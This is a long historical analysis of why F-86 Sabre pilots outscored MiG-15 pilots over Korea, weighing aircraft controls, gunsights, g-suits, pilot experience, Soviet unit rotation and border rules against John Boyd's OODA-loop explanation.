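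Robinson now thinks that the Korean example was decisive in spreading the loop beyond the military. The books show how often Boyd's admirers used it, and a story about an underdog aircraft and a former Sabre pilot is easy to remember. But most of "Patterns of Conflict", which takes up more than 300 pages of Brown and Osinga's collection, is about war on land, and Korea occupied only a few minutes of the 1989 lecture. The Marines who adopted Boyd's ideas had many other examples to persuade them, and nobody has shown how many would have hesitated without this one.

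## Did the Sabre's design let its pilots act faster?

Boyd credited the Sabre's success partly to a canopy that let its pilot see more and hydraulic controls that let him change maneuver sooner. Test pilots could check both claims, and their findings largely supported the one about the controls. The MiG-15 rolled slowly and became hard to control at speeds that the Sabre handled well. It is much less clear that these advantages decided many fights. The Sabre's controls improved in the middle of the war without an obvious jump in its results, and better gunsights arrived at about the same time. In other wars, most pilots who lost a fight never saw their attacker, so they did not lose by falling behind in a series of maneuvers.

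### How the controls worked

A pilot rolls an aircraft with the ailerons, hinged surfaces on the wings, and raises or lowers the nose with the elevators on the tail. Air pushes back against these surfaces with a force that grows roughly with the square of speed, so it is about four times as strong at 600 miles per hour as at 300. Without mechanical help, a pilot who knows which maneuver to make may not be strong enough to move the controls.

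All the Sabres in Korea had some hydraulic assistance in their flight controls. Smithsonian magazine's *To Snatch a Sabre* explains that in the F-86A, cables ran from the pilot's controls to hydraulic actuators, which moved the surfaces. The F-86E replaced the cables with a completely hydraulic system. Its pilots could no longer feel the air's resistance, so the designers used weights and springs to give the stick an artificial feel that was light enough for combat.

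The E's horizontal tail also moved as a single piece. Near the speed of sound, shock waves on the tail make an ordinary elevator much less effective, and moving the whole surface avoids this problem.

| Aircraft | Reached Korea | Controls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-86A | December 1950 | Cables to hydraulic actuators | |
| F-86E | Mid-1951 | Fully hydraulic, with a one-piece moving tail | About 480 lb heavier; radar gunsight |
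| F-86F | Mid-1952 | As on the E | Stronger engine; later a larger wing |
| MiG-15bis | 1951 | Soviet engineers later added hydraulic systems for the elevator and ailerons | Larger speed brake, also added later |

The Soviets made those changes to the MiG after studying an F-86A that had crash-landed on a Korean mudflat in October 1951. Some MiGs may therefore have had better controls by the end of the war, though Smithsonian magazine does not report when the modified aircraft reached the front. The Soviets also tried a one-piece moving tail on a MiG-17. When the test pilot let go of the stick, the aircraft pitched up and down nine times in eight seconds and threw him against the canopy. The Soviets left this tail off the MiG-17 but used it on the MiG-19, so they evidently considered the design useful.

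### Did results improve when the new controls arrived?

The Air Force credited its Sabre pilots with an average of 18 MiGs a month in 1951, 31 in 1952 and 41 in the first seven months of 1953. Werrell attributes the rise partly to the arrival of the F-86E, but he also notes that the Air Force formed a second Sabre unit in December 1951. With two units fighting, monthly credits per unit fell from 18 in 1951 to about 16 in 1952. This measure is crude, because the units were not always at full strength and the number of MiGs they met varied. Still, if the E's new controls had made each Sabre much deadlier, credits per unit would probably have risen.

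Ratios based on both sides' losses also changed little. In the first eight months, when the Americans flew mostly A models, they destroyed 1.36 MiGs for each Sabre lost. Dildy and Thompson, whose figures Robinson quotes, put the ratio at 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, the 303rd and 324th. The 324th reached China in April 1951 and both divisions left early in 1952, so their pilots faced the E as well as the A. The two periods overlap, and the E made up only part of the Sabre force, so the comparison could easily hide a modest improvement, though it would be less likely to hide a large one.

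The canopy does not explain the later rise in kills, since Sabres had it from their first mission. Meanwhile, less experienced pilots replaced the elite Soviet divisions, and Chinese and North Korean pilots did more of the fighting. Americans also crossed the Yalu more often than the official history of the war long indicated. Any of these could have raised the number of kills without a change in the aircraft.

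### What test pilots learned from the defector's MiG

No Kum-Sok landed his MiG-15bis at Kimpo on September 21, 1953, two months after the armistice. The Air Force took the aircraft to Kadena Air Base on Okinawa, where the pilots who flew it included Major Chuck Yeager, Captain Tom Collins and Major General Albert Boyd. They learned from No what to avoid. *The MiG-15 and the Kadena connection* (Burrett, 2010) quotes Yeager calling the MiG-15 a "quirky airplane that has killed a lot of its pilots."

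The table combines the Kadena findings with what American pilots knew of the Sabre.

| | MiG-15bis | Sabre |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of roll | Slow | Faster |
| Control at high airspeed | Poor, with a stiffening stick | Light stick forces in the E and F |
| Speed limit | Official limit of Mach 0.92; uncontrollable at about 0.98 | Could pass Mach 1 in a dive |
| Stalls and spins | No warning of a stall; some spins unrecoverable | Could also stall and spin in a hard turn |
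| Canopy in a fast descent | Frosted over | Defroster usually kept it clear |

Werrell explains that a fight could take a pilot from 40,000 feet almost to the ground in very little time, and that a MiG's cold canopy would frost over as it dropped into humid air. The MiG pilot could then lose sight of the Sabre he was fighting. This frosting is probably the best physical evidence for Boyd's claim that the Sabre pilot could observe more, although Boyd emphasized the shape of the canopy.

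Accounts of the tests disagree about the overall verdict. The official summary in Taylor calls the Sabre "definitely a far superior airplane," while Burrett reports that the evaluators found the two nearly equal in performance and thought pilot experience mattered most. The verdicts may rest on different criteria. The MiG performed better in climb and acceleration, but it was unpleasant and sometimes dangerous to handle.

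A wartime Air Force comparison rated the Sabre less favorably. In *Australian Archives*, HoHun summarizes the archived document as giving the F-86E only one advantage, a "limited" one in dives at Mach 0.95 or faster. The Air Force based that comparison on what its pilots had seen in combat, and a Sabre pilot could see a MiG climb away from him but could not feel how heavy its stick was. The Kadena tests are therefore better evidence on handling.

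The Sabre's light controls let pilots point the nose somewhere new very quickly, but could also make it harder to hold the nose still while firing. In the Air Proving Ground Command's *Operational Suitability Test of the F-86F Airplane* (1953), pilots attacking ground targets found small corrections to their aim very difficult at high speed. They tended to move the stick too far, setting off oscillations they struggled to stop. Above 480 knots with bombs or tanks under the wings, the aircraft could become uncontrollable. The problem may have been milder in MiG Alley, where Sabre pilots normally dropped their tanks before a fight, but the testers had no time to assess the F-86F in air combat.

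### A faster aircraft or a faster mind?

Suppose a MiG is 1,000 feet behind a Sabre, and both are flying at 800 feet per second in a 4 g turn, which changes their heading by about 9 degrees each second. The Sabre pilot reverses his turn. The MiG pilot sees this at once and makes the right decision, but his aircraft takes half a second longer to roll into the new turn. His nose is now about 4.5 degrees behind where it should be, which at 1,000 feet puts his aim off by nearly 80 feet, about twice the length of a Sabre.

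The half second is an invented figure, since the published summaries of the Kadena tests contain no figure for the MiG's roll, only the finding that it was slow. But the example shows how much a small difference in response can matter to a pilot trying to shoot. The Sabre can gain this advantage even if the MiG pilot thinks just as fast, isn't confused, and knows exactly why he missed.

Boyd's loop adds the pilot's delay and the aircraft's delay together, which makes sense for a pilot in a dogfight, who cares only about the total. But testing whether a quick aircraft confused its opponent requires separating the two delays. If a MiG pilot was becoming disoriented, he should have taken longer to react to each new turn, while his aircraft's delay stayed about the same. Measuring this would require knowing both when he moved the stick and when the MiG began to roll, and gun-camera film from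 Korea can show only the roll.

A more modest claim is that a stiff stick tires a pilot and leaves him less attention for watching the rest of the sky. The Kadena results make this plausible, but they do not show how often MiG pilots lost their aircraft because of it.

### MiGs that crashed without being fired on

Robinson blames a design flaw for the loss of many of the MiGs that, according to the 1955 University of Chicago report, went down without a Sabre firing at them. At extremely high speed, a MiG could suddenly flip into a spin, which the Russians called *valezhka*. The problem probably began when air flowing over the wings passed the speed of sound, even though the aircraft had not. Shock waves then formed and reduced the lift. If one wing lost more lift than the other, it dropped, and the pilot had to raise it with ailerons that had become stiff and weak.

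Small differences between the wings would have made this worse. Air & Space Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* describes uneven workmanship in early MiG production and links the poor performance of some aircraft to wings that did not exactly match. Two pilots could therefore fly the same dive in different MiGs and get different results.

Robinson also suggests that some Sabre pilots saw a MiG flip over while they were firing and wrongly assumed they had hit it. The MiG would still have been destroyed, but the credited kill would be little evidence of how well the pilot shot.

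Spins probably caused too few losses to account for much of the kill ratio. In 1952 and 1953, American pilots saw 35 MiGs go into spins that ended in a crash or a bailout, equal to about 5 percent of the roughly 660 MiGs credited to Sabres in those years. Removing all 35 from the official total would lower the ratio only from 10.2 to 9.7. Other MiGs may have spun and crashed unseen, but the Air Force would have had little basis for crediting those.

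Robinson goes too far in concluding that these losses had nothing to do with the OODA loop. A flaw explains why a MiG went out of control above a certain speed, but not why its pilot was flying that fast. He may have dived in panic with a Sabre behind him. He may also have made a sensible choice to dive and been unlucky with his aircraft's wings, or been too inexperienced to know the limit. Of these explanations, only panic fits Boyd's account of a mind breaking down under pressure.

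Boyd's explanation fits better when a MiG stalled at lower speed because its pilot pulled too hard in a turn, as he might well do when trying to keep up with a Sabre's reversals. Even then, the aircraft's design affected whether he could recover. Air & Space Magazine recounts that the American ace Charles Cleveland once turned so tightly to escape a MiG that his Sabre stalled and briefly spun. He recovered and went on fighting in Korea. A MiG pilot who made the same mistake could end up in a spin he could not stop.

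Pressure from a Sabre may have caused some of these errors, and the MiG's design made them more likely to be fatal. If the Chicago report's case records describe the moments before each loss, cases where a MiG spun after several quick reversals would support Boyd's theory, but cases where it flipped over in a straight dive would not.

### The gunsight and the g-suit

A pilot shooting at a jet crossing in front of him has to aim well ahead of it, because it keeps moving while the bullets are in the air. In Korea, according to Stillion, this lead could be 100 meters (nearly nine times the length of a Sabre) or more. A pilot needs to know how far away the target is and how fast his line of sight to it is turning to calculate the lead.

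The new Sabre gunsight, the A-1C(M), used radar to measure the range and calculated how far ahead of the target to aim. It was very accurate out to about 3,000 feet. The MiG's sight was a manual design from 1939. Vadim Matskevic, the Soviet engineer who compared the two after the Sabre's capture, reported that the American sight was better. Writing this was risky under Stalin, and Smithsonian magazine says about 30 other engineers denounced him for it.

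Many American pilots doubted the sight's value. The Air Force had rushed it to Korea without enough spare parts or training, and it often failed. Some of the older aces wanted to remove it to save 200 pounds. Werrell repeats a story that Francis Gabreski, the top American ace against Germany in the Second World War, said he could do as well with chewing gum on the windscreen. Younger aces replied that the sight would make the average pilot a better shot.

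The historian Steven Fino, in *Tiger Check* (2017), describes this as a dispute over what made a good fighter pilot, and whether a great machine made the job easier or a great pilot succeeded despite a badly designed one. Fino finds that the gunsight became more reliable after mid-1952 and that pilots who studied its manual and practiced with it got better results. During the last six months of the war, many Sabre pilots said it had helped them shoot down MiGs. The gain therefore depended partly on the pilot's willingness to learn.

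The later F-86F had a similar sight, and the Air Proving Ground Command estimated that an experienced fighter-bomber pilot who had never used this family of sights would need about five days to become familiar with it. Maintaining the sight also required highly trained technicians.

The gunsight is a serious rival to Boyd's explanation because it could increase kills without making anyone maneuver faster. A pilot who got behind MiGs no more often than before would still hit them more often. The E and the F had both the new sight and the new controls, so an improvement after the E arrived could have come from either the sight or the controls.

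Boyd left the gunsight out of his Korean example. Robinson suspects that Boyd sided with the pilots who disliked it, but this is only an inference from his later opposition to complicated radar equipment on the F-15. Boyd could have argued that the sight sped up the loop by doing a calculation for the pilot, but then one of the best examples of his theory would have been a complicated gadget of the kind his allies usually distrusted.

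American pilots also had g-suits. In a hard turn, blood drains from a pilot's head, and he may lose his vision and then pass out. The suit inflated around his waist, thighs and calves to slow this, which let him withstand another 1 to 2 g. If the aircraft can manage it, going from 5 g to 6 g at 800 feet per second raises the rate of turn by about 20 percent, from 11.3 to 13.6 degrees per second. Even in turns that a pilot without a suit could withstand, a pilot wearing one could see and think more clearly.

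MiG pilots had no g-suits, and Werrell says the Russians wanted to capture the American suit and gunsight most of all. They also copied ideas from the Sabre's controls, so their engineers evidently saw value in all three, but we can't tell from this which of the three helped most in combat.

### Pilots who never saw their attacker

The Sabre's controls could help in a dogfight only if both pilots knew they were fighting. In the 1970s the US Air Force studied 112 air combat engagements from the Vietnam War and concluded that 80 percent of the airmen shot down had been unaware of the attack. Gerd Barkhorn, a German ace with 301 victories in the Second World War, estimated that 80 to 90 percent of his victims had not suspected anything. Stillion, who gives both percentages, reports that Barkhorn thought maneuvering fights were dangerous and seldom worth the trouble.

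Neither figure comes from Korea. Many aircraft in Vietnam carried guided missiles, which pilots could fire from farther away than guns. Barkhorn flew propeller fighters, and his estimate relies on his memory of what other pilots had noticed. Still, the two figures are close even though the weapons in the two wars were very different. There are good reasons to expect something similar in Korea, where pilots also had to find one another mainly by eye.

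Stillion explains that sharp vision covers a cone only about 2 degrees wide, so a pilot searching the sky is unlikely to notice another aircraft until it is within about two nautical miles. Two jets flying head-on at 800 feet per second each would close that distance in less than eight seconds. A pilot attacking from behind closes more slowly, but he can approach through the area his opponent has the most trouble seeing.

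The Soviets worried about unseen attacks in Korea. Matskevic designed a receiver for the MiG's tail that picked up the radar signal from a Sabre's gunsight and sounded a tone in the pilot's earphones. In May 1952 he brought ten sets to the front. Pilots distrusted them at first because of false alarms. Then a regimental commander heard the tone, looked back twice without seeing anything, and switched the receiver off. A minute later he grew uneasy and turned it on again, just in time to spot two Sabres closing in to fire. He turned sharply and got away with minor damage. Matskevic, who was proud of his invention, later said it had saved many pilots. The incident shows that a MiG pilot could look behind him and still miss a Sabre, though it does not show how common unseen attacks were.

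If the Vietnam figure held for Korea, 80 of every 100 pilots shot down would have had no chance to answer the attack. The Sabre's quick controls could have confused only the other 20, by outpacing them in the exchange of moves that Boyd described, and some of those 20 would have lost for other reasons.

Boyd's defenders can reasonably reply that observation is the first stage of the loop, and a pilot who sees his enemy first has an advantage there. Stillion attributes surprise to better situational awareness, meaning a better understanding of where everyone is and what they are doing. He also notes that the method of Erich Hartmann, the highest-scoring German ace, closely resembles Boyd's loop. Hartmann's steps were to see, decide, attack and break away. A clear canopy and a working defroster would help with the first step.

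With this reply, the loop still describes what a pilot has to do, but much of the claim about tempo is lost. An unsuspecting MiG pilot doesn't know there is anything to react to, so he hasn't gone through the loop too slowly. The Sabre pilot could take a minute to decide and still win. MiG pilots sometimes had the advantage of surprise too, because they often started higher and could choose when to attack.

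Gun-camera film could partly answer the question for Korea, because it may show whether a MiG was flying straight or already turning hard when the first bullets hit it. A historian could sort the surviving film this way to estimate how many of the MiG pilots had begun to defend themselves, though some of those turning would have been avoiding a different Sabre.

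## How much did pilot experience explain?

Sabre pilots' results depended heavily on whom they were fighting. By Dildy and Thompson's count, they destroyed 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet divisions and 9.07 against all other MiG units. The pilots differed far more than the aircraft did. Both sides improved their aircraft during the war, but probably not enough to explain a sixfold difference.

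### Who was in the cockpits?

The first Sabre wing in Korea had leaders who had shot down many aircraft in the Second World War. Lieutenant Colonel John Meyer had 24 victories from that war and Lieutenant Colonel Glenn Eagleston had 18.5, according to the Air Force History and Museums Program. Six Air Force pilots became aces in both wars, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Aces of Two Wars*. But many of the younger American pilots had only recently learned to fly.

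The table gives flying hours where figures are available. The hours for the three top American aces come from Werrell and are as of about the time each man scored his fifth victory.

| Pilots | Flying time |
|---|---|
| Manuel Fernandez (14.5 victories) | about 2,100 hours in all |
| James Jabara (15) | about 1,800 hours in all |
| Joseph McConnell (16) | about 1,100 hours in all |
| A newly graduated American pilot | about 350 hours in all |
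| Most pilots of the Soviet 97th and 190th Divisions | 50 to 60 hours in the MiG-15 |
| Chinese pilots finishing their training course | under 100 hours in all, about 20 of them in jets |

The Soviet figure leaves out time in other aircraft, so it isn't directly comparable to the American totals. It comes from *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis, Korean war. Part three* (2019), a post on an enthusiast's blog. The Chinese figure is from Weapons and Warfare, which adds that the course included no gunnery. No comparable averages exist for the North Koreans.

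Pilots did not need long experience of fighter combat to succeed. Jabara had flown 168 combat missions in the Second World War, but Fernandez had seen no combat, and McConnell had failed pilot training and served as a bomber navigator. Fernandez had been a gunnery instructor, though, and had a reputation as one of the best shots in the Air Force.

Many Soviet pilots who fought the Sabres in 1951 were also veterans of the Second World War. The 303rd and 324th divisions, which Dildy and Thompson single out, did most of the Soviet fighting from the spring of that year. Nikolai Sutyagin of the 303rd claimed 21 American aircraft, more than any other pilot on either side, though Soviet claims were generally far too high. The 97th and 190th divisions, which replaced them in early 1952, came from the Soviet air defense force. Weapons and Warfare says their pilots had trained to intercept bombers,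 not to dogfight.

American pilots noticed that MiG pilots varied in skill but did not know why. Taylor reports that they called the few excellent pilots "honchos" and the far more numerous poor ones "recruits," and believed that most of the honchos were Russian. Soviet veterans have since confirmed this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. But the record of the 97th and 190th shows that not every Russian pilot was a honcho.

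Major Frederick Blesse fought one of the good MiG pilots through four or five minutes of loops and rolls. After Blesse hit him, the pilot put his aircraft into a spin at 15,000 feet and fired his cannon on the way down, apparently to lighten the nose. He recovered at 1,800 feet, already heading for the Yalu, but Blesse caught him again. The recruits, by contrast, sometimes forgot to drop their external fuel tanks, fired wildly, or ejected before anyone had seriously threatened them.

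### What the Soviets lost by replacing whole units

American pilots went home individually after about 100 missions, so a Sabre squadron always had some men near the end of their tours. The Soviets sent home entire divisions. The 97th replaced the 303rd at the end of January 1952, and the 190th replaced the 324th the following month.

The Chinese also replaced whole units at once. An intelligence digest from the CIA (1951) reported that MiGs of the Chinese 4th Air Division left Antung on October 21, 1951. That same day, 50 MiGs arrived from Mukden, where the 3rd Division had been based. The next day, 24 MiGs of the 3rd Division took off for combat over Korea.

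Suppose every pilot flies 100 missions at the same pace. If pilots arrive one by one at regular intervals, about a tenth of the squadron has flown fewer than 10 missions at any time, and another tenth has flown more than 90. If they all arrive together, everyone is a beginner for the first tenth of the tour and a veteran for the last tenth. Pilots average about 50 missions of experience over the whole tour under both systems, but when they all arrive together, the beginners have no veterans in the squadron to learn from.

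The Americans made good use of their veterans. According to Taylor, each unit put an experienced combat pilot in charge of training the newcomers, whose first two or three missions were short and relatively safe. In a flight of four Sabres, the least experienced man usually flew as the leader's wingman. By contrast, the first pilots of a new Soviet division had to work out for themselves how Sabre pilots fought. Robinson reports that the historian Michael Napier thinks the lack of veterans sharply reduced the replacement divisions' effectiveness.

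Language barriers made it harder for the three communist air forces to share what they knew. Lieutenant General Samuel Anderson, commander of the Fifth Air Force, said in September 1953 that Russians, Chinese and Koreans generally flew in separate formations because they could not understand one another's orders (*Soviet Pilots in Korea*, Papers Past). A Soviet veteran could therefore teach Chinese pilots on the ground but could not easily lead them in combat.

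Colonel Ben Preston, who commanded the U.S. 4th Fighter Group, saw a repeating cycle among MiG pilots. New pilots first appeared in ragged formations about 5,000 feet above the Sabres and stayed out of the fight. Once their formations improved, a few experienced men made diving attacks while the rest watched. Then the whole group joined in, which led to some hard fights. Soon afterward a new group arrived, as ragged as the first. Preston was guessing about the training program behind this cycle, but his account fits the replacement of whole units. Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise reports that MiG pilots were most competent when their division was about to leave.

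The Soviets' reason for replacing two successful divisions with such weak ones is unclear. Some older pilots suspected that General Yevgeny Savitsky, who commanded the air defense fighters, was jealous and wanted his own divisions to have a turn. Weapons and Warfare says no one has established whether this was true. Replacing pilots individually would have let the newcomers learn from experienced pilots, but it would not have made up for their poor earlier training.

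Soviet losses rose after the change. The 64th Fighter Aviation Corps reported losing 71 aircraft in the 15 months through January 1952, or about five a month. The blog post counts 81 MiGs lost to Sabres in the following six months, or more than 13 a month. A second Sabre wing was now in combat, so losses would probably have risen somewhat even if the Soviet pilots had been as good as before.

### How the ratio changed over time

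Kross gave a kill ratio of 4.9 to 1 through December 1952 and 20 to 1 in the last months of the war, which seems to show the same effect as Dildy and Thompson's figures. He attributed both ratios to the F-86, but they almost certainly cover all Air Force aircraft.

The evidence is in a table in Millikan and Frick (1970), *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning*. The two Air Force analysts took quarterly totals for all aircraft types from an official summary of the war. Through December 1952, 607 enemy aircraft and 124 American ones were lost, or 4.9 to 1. In 1953, the totals were 293 and 15, or 19.5 to 1. Kross's numbers therefore include American bombers and older fighters among the losses, and propeller aircraft among the victories.

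These totals also use American kill credits, so the ratio could have risen simply because officers accepted more doubtful claims. To test this, the table below replaces the credits with the losses that the Soviets and Chinese admitted. It spreads the 75 MiGs that the Chinese lost between November 1951 and May 1952 evenly over those months.

| Period | US Air Force aircraft lost in air combat | Enemy aircraft credited | Ratio from credits | Soviet and Chinese losses admitted | Ratio from admitted losses |
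|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1950 to December 1951 | 60 | 192 | 3.2 | about 92 | 1.5 |
| 1952 | 59 | 383 | 6.5 | about 291 | 4.9 |
| January to July 1953 | 15 | 293 | 19.5 | 160 | 10.7 |

The ratio rises about sixfold using credited kills and sevenfold using admitted losses, so more generous crediting cannot explain the increase. The 1953 figure is the least certain. Weapons and Warfare gives 19 Sabres lost to MiGs that year and a lower figure of 47 Soviet losses. Adding the 84 Chinese losses produces a ratio of 6.9 to 1, still far above the ratio for 1951.

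The opponents changed over the same period. On these figures, Chinese pilots accounted for about a quarter of the admitted losses in the first period and just over half in 1953. But part of the rise came from changes on the American side. The MiGs forced the B-29s to stop flying daytime missions in late 1951, and with fewer bombers exposed, the Air Force would have lost fewer aircraft even against the same MiG pilots. Dildy and Thompson avoid this problem by counting only Sabres.

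### Working out the mixture

Dildy and Thompson's overall ratio of 5.835 to 1 is an average of their two separate ratios. Because Sabre losses are the bottom half of each ratio, each one counts in proportion to the Sabres lost against that group. If *f* is the share of Sabre losses that came against the two elite divisions, then

5.835 = 1.4*f* + 9.07(1 − *f*)

*f* = (9.07 − 5.835) ÷ (9.07 − 1.4) = 0.42

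So about 42 percent of the Sabres were lost fighting the 303rd and 324th. If 97 Sabres were lost, as their ratio implies, about 41 were lost to the elite divisions and 56 to everyone else. Multiplying these losses by the two ratios gives about 57 MiGs lost by the elite divisions and 508 by the others. The total matches their starting figure of 566 MiGs, apart from rounding.

The two divisions therefore caused more than two fifths of the Sabre losses but suffered only a tenth of the MiG losses. The figure of 57 is also consistent with the Soviet corps's report of 71 aircraft lost through January 1952, because that total includes other units and losses to other American aircraft.

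The table shows what the overall ratio would have been with a different mix of opponents. Each group's own ratio stays the same throughout.

| Share of Sabre losses against the elite divisions | Overall ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| 25 percent | 7.2 |
| 42 percent (the actual mix) | 5.8 |
| 50 percent | 5.2 |
| 75 percent | 3.3 |
| All | 1.4 |

If the elite divisions had stayed longer, the Sabre might have finished the war with a kill ratio of 3 to 1, even with the same aircraft on both sides. These figures would not produce a ratio of 10 to 1 even if the Americans had never met those divisions.

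The kill ratio changed more than sixfold with the opponent, which is a serious problem for explaining it by the Sabre's canopy and controls. The Sabre had these features whether the MiG pilot was a Soviet veteran or a Chinese beginner. If they gave the Sabre pilot a fixed advantage, they cannot by themselves explain why the ratio changed so much.

If the Americans and the elite Soviets were about equally skilled, the 1.4 figure gives a rough idea of what the Sabre itself contributed. That contribution includes the controls, canopy, gunsight and g-suit, minus whatever the MiG gained from its better climb and ceiling. The Sabre contributed more than that if the Soviets were better pilots than the Americans, and less if they were worse.

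Experience did not explain all of the remaining difference. The Chinese flew the older MiG-15 until the autumn of 1952, while the Americans were receiving the more powerful F-86F. Sabres also caught many MiGs taking off or landing, when skill was of little use.

The Sabre's controls may also have decided some fights against inexperienced MiG pilots while hardly affecting fights against experienced ones. An experienced pilot knew that he could climb away from a Sabre that kept reversing its turn, while a beginner might try to follow it. This is probably the best defense of Boyd's account of the Sabre, but it makes the aircraft's advantage depend on the MiG pilot's experience.

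Hankins, now a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, also gives pilot skill much of the credit. In Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*, he considers an overall kill ratio of five or six to one reasonable because the Americans had a greater advantage in skill over the Chinese and North Koreans than over the Soviets.

### A few pilots scored many of the kills

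Differences among the American pilots suggest the same thing, since they all flew Sabres. According to Taylor, 38 aces accounted for 305.5 of the 810 enemy aircraft that Sabre pilots claimed, or 38 percent.

In March 1953, Far East Air Forces compared pilots who had destroyed MiGs with those who had not. The successful pilots had flown an average of 118 missions in the Second World War and the others an average of four. About two thirds of the successful group were over 28, and about two thirds of the others were under 25.

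The contrast exaggerates the effect of experience because commanders usually gave the lead, and so most of the shooting, to experienced men. A gifted 23-year-old could fly many missions as a wingman without getting a good shot. A fair test would compare veterans and newcomers flying in the same position, but the published summary does not.

Experienced pilots may also do better because the weaker ones are already dead. The analyst Herbert Weiss, whose work Millikan and Frick reprint, studied what he called decisive combats, in which a pilot either scored a victory or was killed. He used records from French, American and German units in the First World War and a German unit in the Second. The risk of death fell about twentyfold over a pilot's first five decisive combats and then leveled off at around 2 percent. Weiss put the risk for American aces in Korea at 1 to 3 percent.

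Weiss doubted that anyone could learn so much in five fights. He thought combat was mostly removing the less capable pilots. If 10 good pilots each have a 95 percent chance of surviving a decisive combat and 90 poor ones each have a 50 percent chance, the group's risk of death in the first combat is about 46 percent. After five combats, roughly eight good pilots and three poor ones remain, and the group's risk has fallen to 17 percent, although no one has learned anything.

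Millikan and Frick found a significant upward trend in the American kill ratio over Korea but could not tell what caused it. American pilots might have learned, weaker pilots might have dropped out, or the enemy might have become worse. They suggested testing pilots in simulators, where a pilot who loses can try again.

The loss of weaker pilots probably raised the average skill of Sabre pilots less than Weiss's model would suggest, because the Americans lost few pilots for the number of victories they claimed. The effect should have been stronger in Soviet and Chinese units. A unit that had suffered heavy losses would have a larger share of good pilots by the end of its tour, but its commanders then sent those survivors home together.

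### Is experience just another kind of speed?

A supporter of Boyd can accept all this evidence and argue, much as Boyd did by 1989, that experience works by speeding up orientation. On this view, the elite Soviet divisions did well because their pilots' loops were nearly as fast as the Americans', and the recruits did badly because their loops were slow.

Experience can help a pilot decide faster in some fights, but it also helps in ways that have little to do with quick decisions. An experienced pilot aims better, knows how hard he can pull before his aircraft spins, and remembers to drop his fuel tanks. He may also know when to refuse a fight. A beginner can get these things wrong even when he has plenty of time.

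The recruits' behavior shows how hard it is to tell slowness from inexperience. A pilot who panics and ejects from an undamaged MiG as soon as he sees a Sabre has not been worn down by the Sabre pilot's faster moves, even though he looks like the confused and helpless opponent that Boyd described.

In the last months of the war, many MiG pilots did not turn when a Sabre attacked. According to a North Korean defector, they knew that turning would expose the cockpit to the Sabre's guns, while the engine and armor behind them could absorb the bullets if they flew straight. So some of the pilots an American might have thought had frozen were flying straight by choice, which may have saved their lives.

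If "faster orientation" includes every benefit of experience, no kill ratio can contradict Boyd's theory. Testing the theory requires a measure of orientation speed that does not depend on combat results.

Researchers could use a simulator to time how quickly experienced and inexperienced pilots respond when an opponent changes maneuver, then compare the combat results of veterans and inexperienced pilots with similar response times. If the veterans still won by nearly the same margin as before, speed would not be the main reason for their success. If most of their advantage disappeared, the result would support the tempo theory.

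Pilots' combat reports might allow a rougher test for Korea. If experience worked mainly by speeding up decisions, the replacement divisions should have trailed the elite ones most in long turning fights, where small delays could add up. If most of their extra losses came in single surprise passes, a slower exchange of moves would not explain those losses.

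## How much did rules, geography and mission explain?

Many of the MiGs that Sabre pilots shot down were taking off, landing or trying to reach a bomber. Many other MiGs flew over Korea without fighting. In the figures available for April to July 1953, Sabre pilots engaged fewer than one in three of the MiGs they saw. Geography mostly favored the MiG pilots, and so did the ban on attacking their bases. But the Sabre pilots gained a good deal from breaking that ban and from facing opponents whose main job was something other than fighting Sabres.

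### Whom the rules protected

The ban on attacking Manchuria gave the MiG force safe airfields. In a chapter of Neufeld and Watson's *Coalition Air Warfare in the Korean War, 1950–1953* (2005), Werrell points out that American airmen had won control of the air in the Second World War partly by bombing factories and airfields. Against the MiGs, they had to win it almost entirely by shooting down aircraft in flight. The border also restricted the bombers. TIME's *AIR WAR*, a wartime report, said that B-29 crews could bomb the Yalu bridges legally only by making a long run parallel to a line down the middle of the 2,500-foot-wide river. That must have made their course easy to predict.

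The Americans also had sanctuaries. MiG pilots based in Manchuria did not bomb or strafe UN bases, ports or troops. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States had warned through intermediaries that it would retaliate for massed attacks by striking the bases they came from. Sabres on the ground were therefore fairly safe, but in June 1951 a Po-2, a Soviet-built biplane that could barely reach 100 miles per hour, dropped a single bomb on the parking area at Suwon. It destroyed one Sabre and damaged eight, none of which are counted in the air combat ratio.

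Soviet secrecy gave the Sabre pilots another refuge. Soviet pilots were not allowed to cross the coast or approach the front line, so a Sabre pilot in trouble could head out over the Yellow Sea. Igor Seidov, whom Robinson quotes, believes that a great many damaged American aircraft escaped this way and that American losses would otherwise have been much higher. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how many Sabres the rule saved, because a damaged one still had a long flight home.

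Rescues at sea saved pilots. On April 12, 1953, a MiG pilot hit Joseph McConnell's Sabre. McConnell flew it as far as the Yellow Sea and bailed out, and a helicopter crew picked him up within minutes. He scored eight of his 16 victories after the rescue. According to the Air Force History and Museums Program, when a MiG pilot came down in the same sea, other MiG pilots broke through the American fighters covering the rescue attempt and strafed him in the water.

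### Crossing the Yalu

When the MiGs first appeared, President Truman, the secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all favored letting pilots chase them across the border. American allies feared a wider war, so Truman's government dropped the idea. Robinson writes that Sabre pilots could enter Chinese airspace during a pursuit in 1952, but Werrell says official policy was to respect the border. The permission probably came from commanders in Korea. Werrell found that several of them allowed crossings and crossed the border themselves, and that many pilots believed the rules permitted it.

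Werrell tells a story about General Frank Everest, who commanded the Fifth Air Force until June 1952. Everest reprimanded two group commanders for border violations and left the room. He then came back to say that if their pilots were going to cross, they should at least turn off the transponders that identified them on radar.

At least half of the American aces in Korea crossed the Yalu, by Werrell's count. Secondhand evidence suggests that only one of the eleven pilots with ten or more victories, Royal Baker, stayed on the Korean side. The Air Force apparently disciplined only two Sabre pilots for crossing. It grounded one of them, McConnell, for two weeks.

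Crossing the border into China had its own dangers. The ace Harold Fischer went down in Manchuria in April 1953, and the Chinese held him until 1955. According to HistoryNet, James Jabara shot down one of four Sabres returning from a sweep in China because he saw their condensation trails coming south over the border and assumed they were MiGs.

### A long flight north

Sabre pilots had 20 minutes in MiG Alley partly because they had to trade patrol time for speed. At first they arrived at about 62 percent of the speed of sound to save fuel. MiG pilots soon learned to dive through these slow formations and get away before the Sabres could accelerate. The Americans then began arriving at more than 85 percent of the speed of sound, which used more fuel and shortened their patrols.

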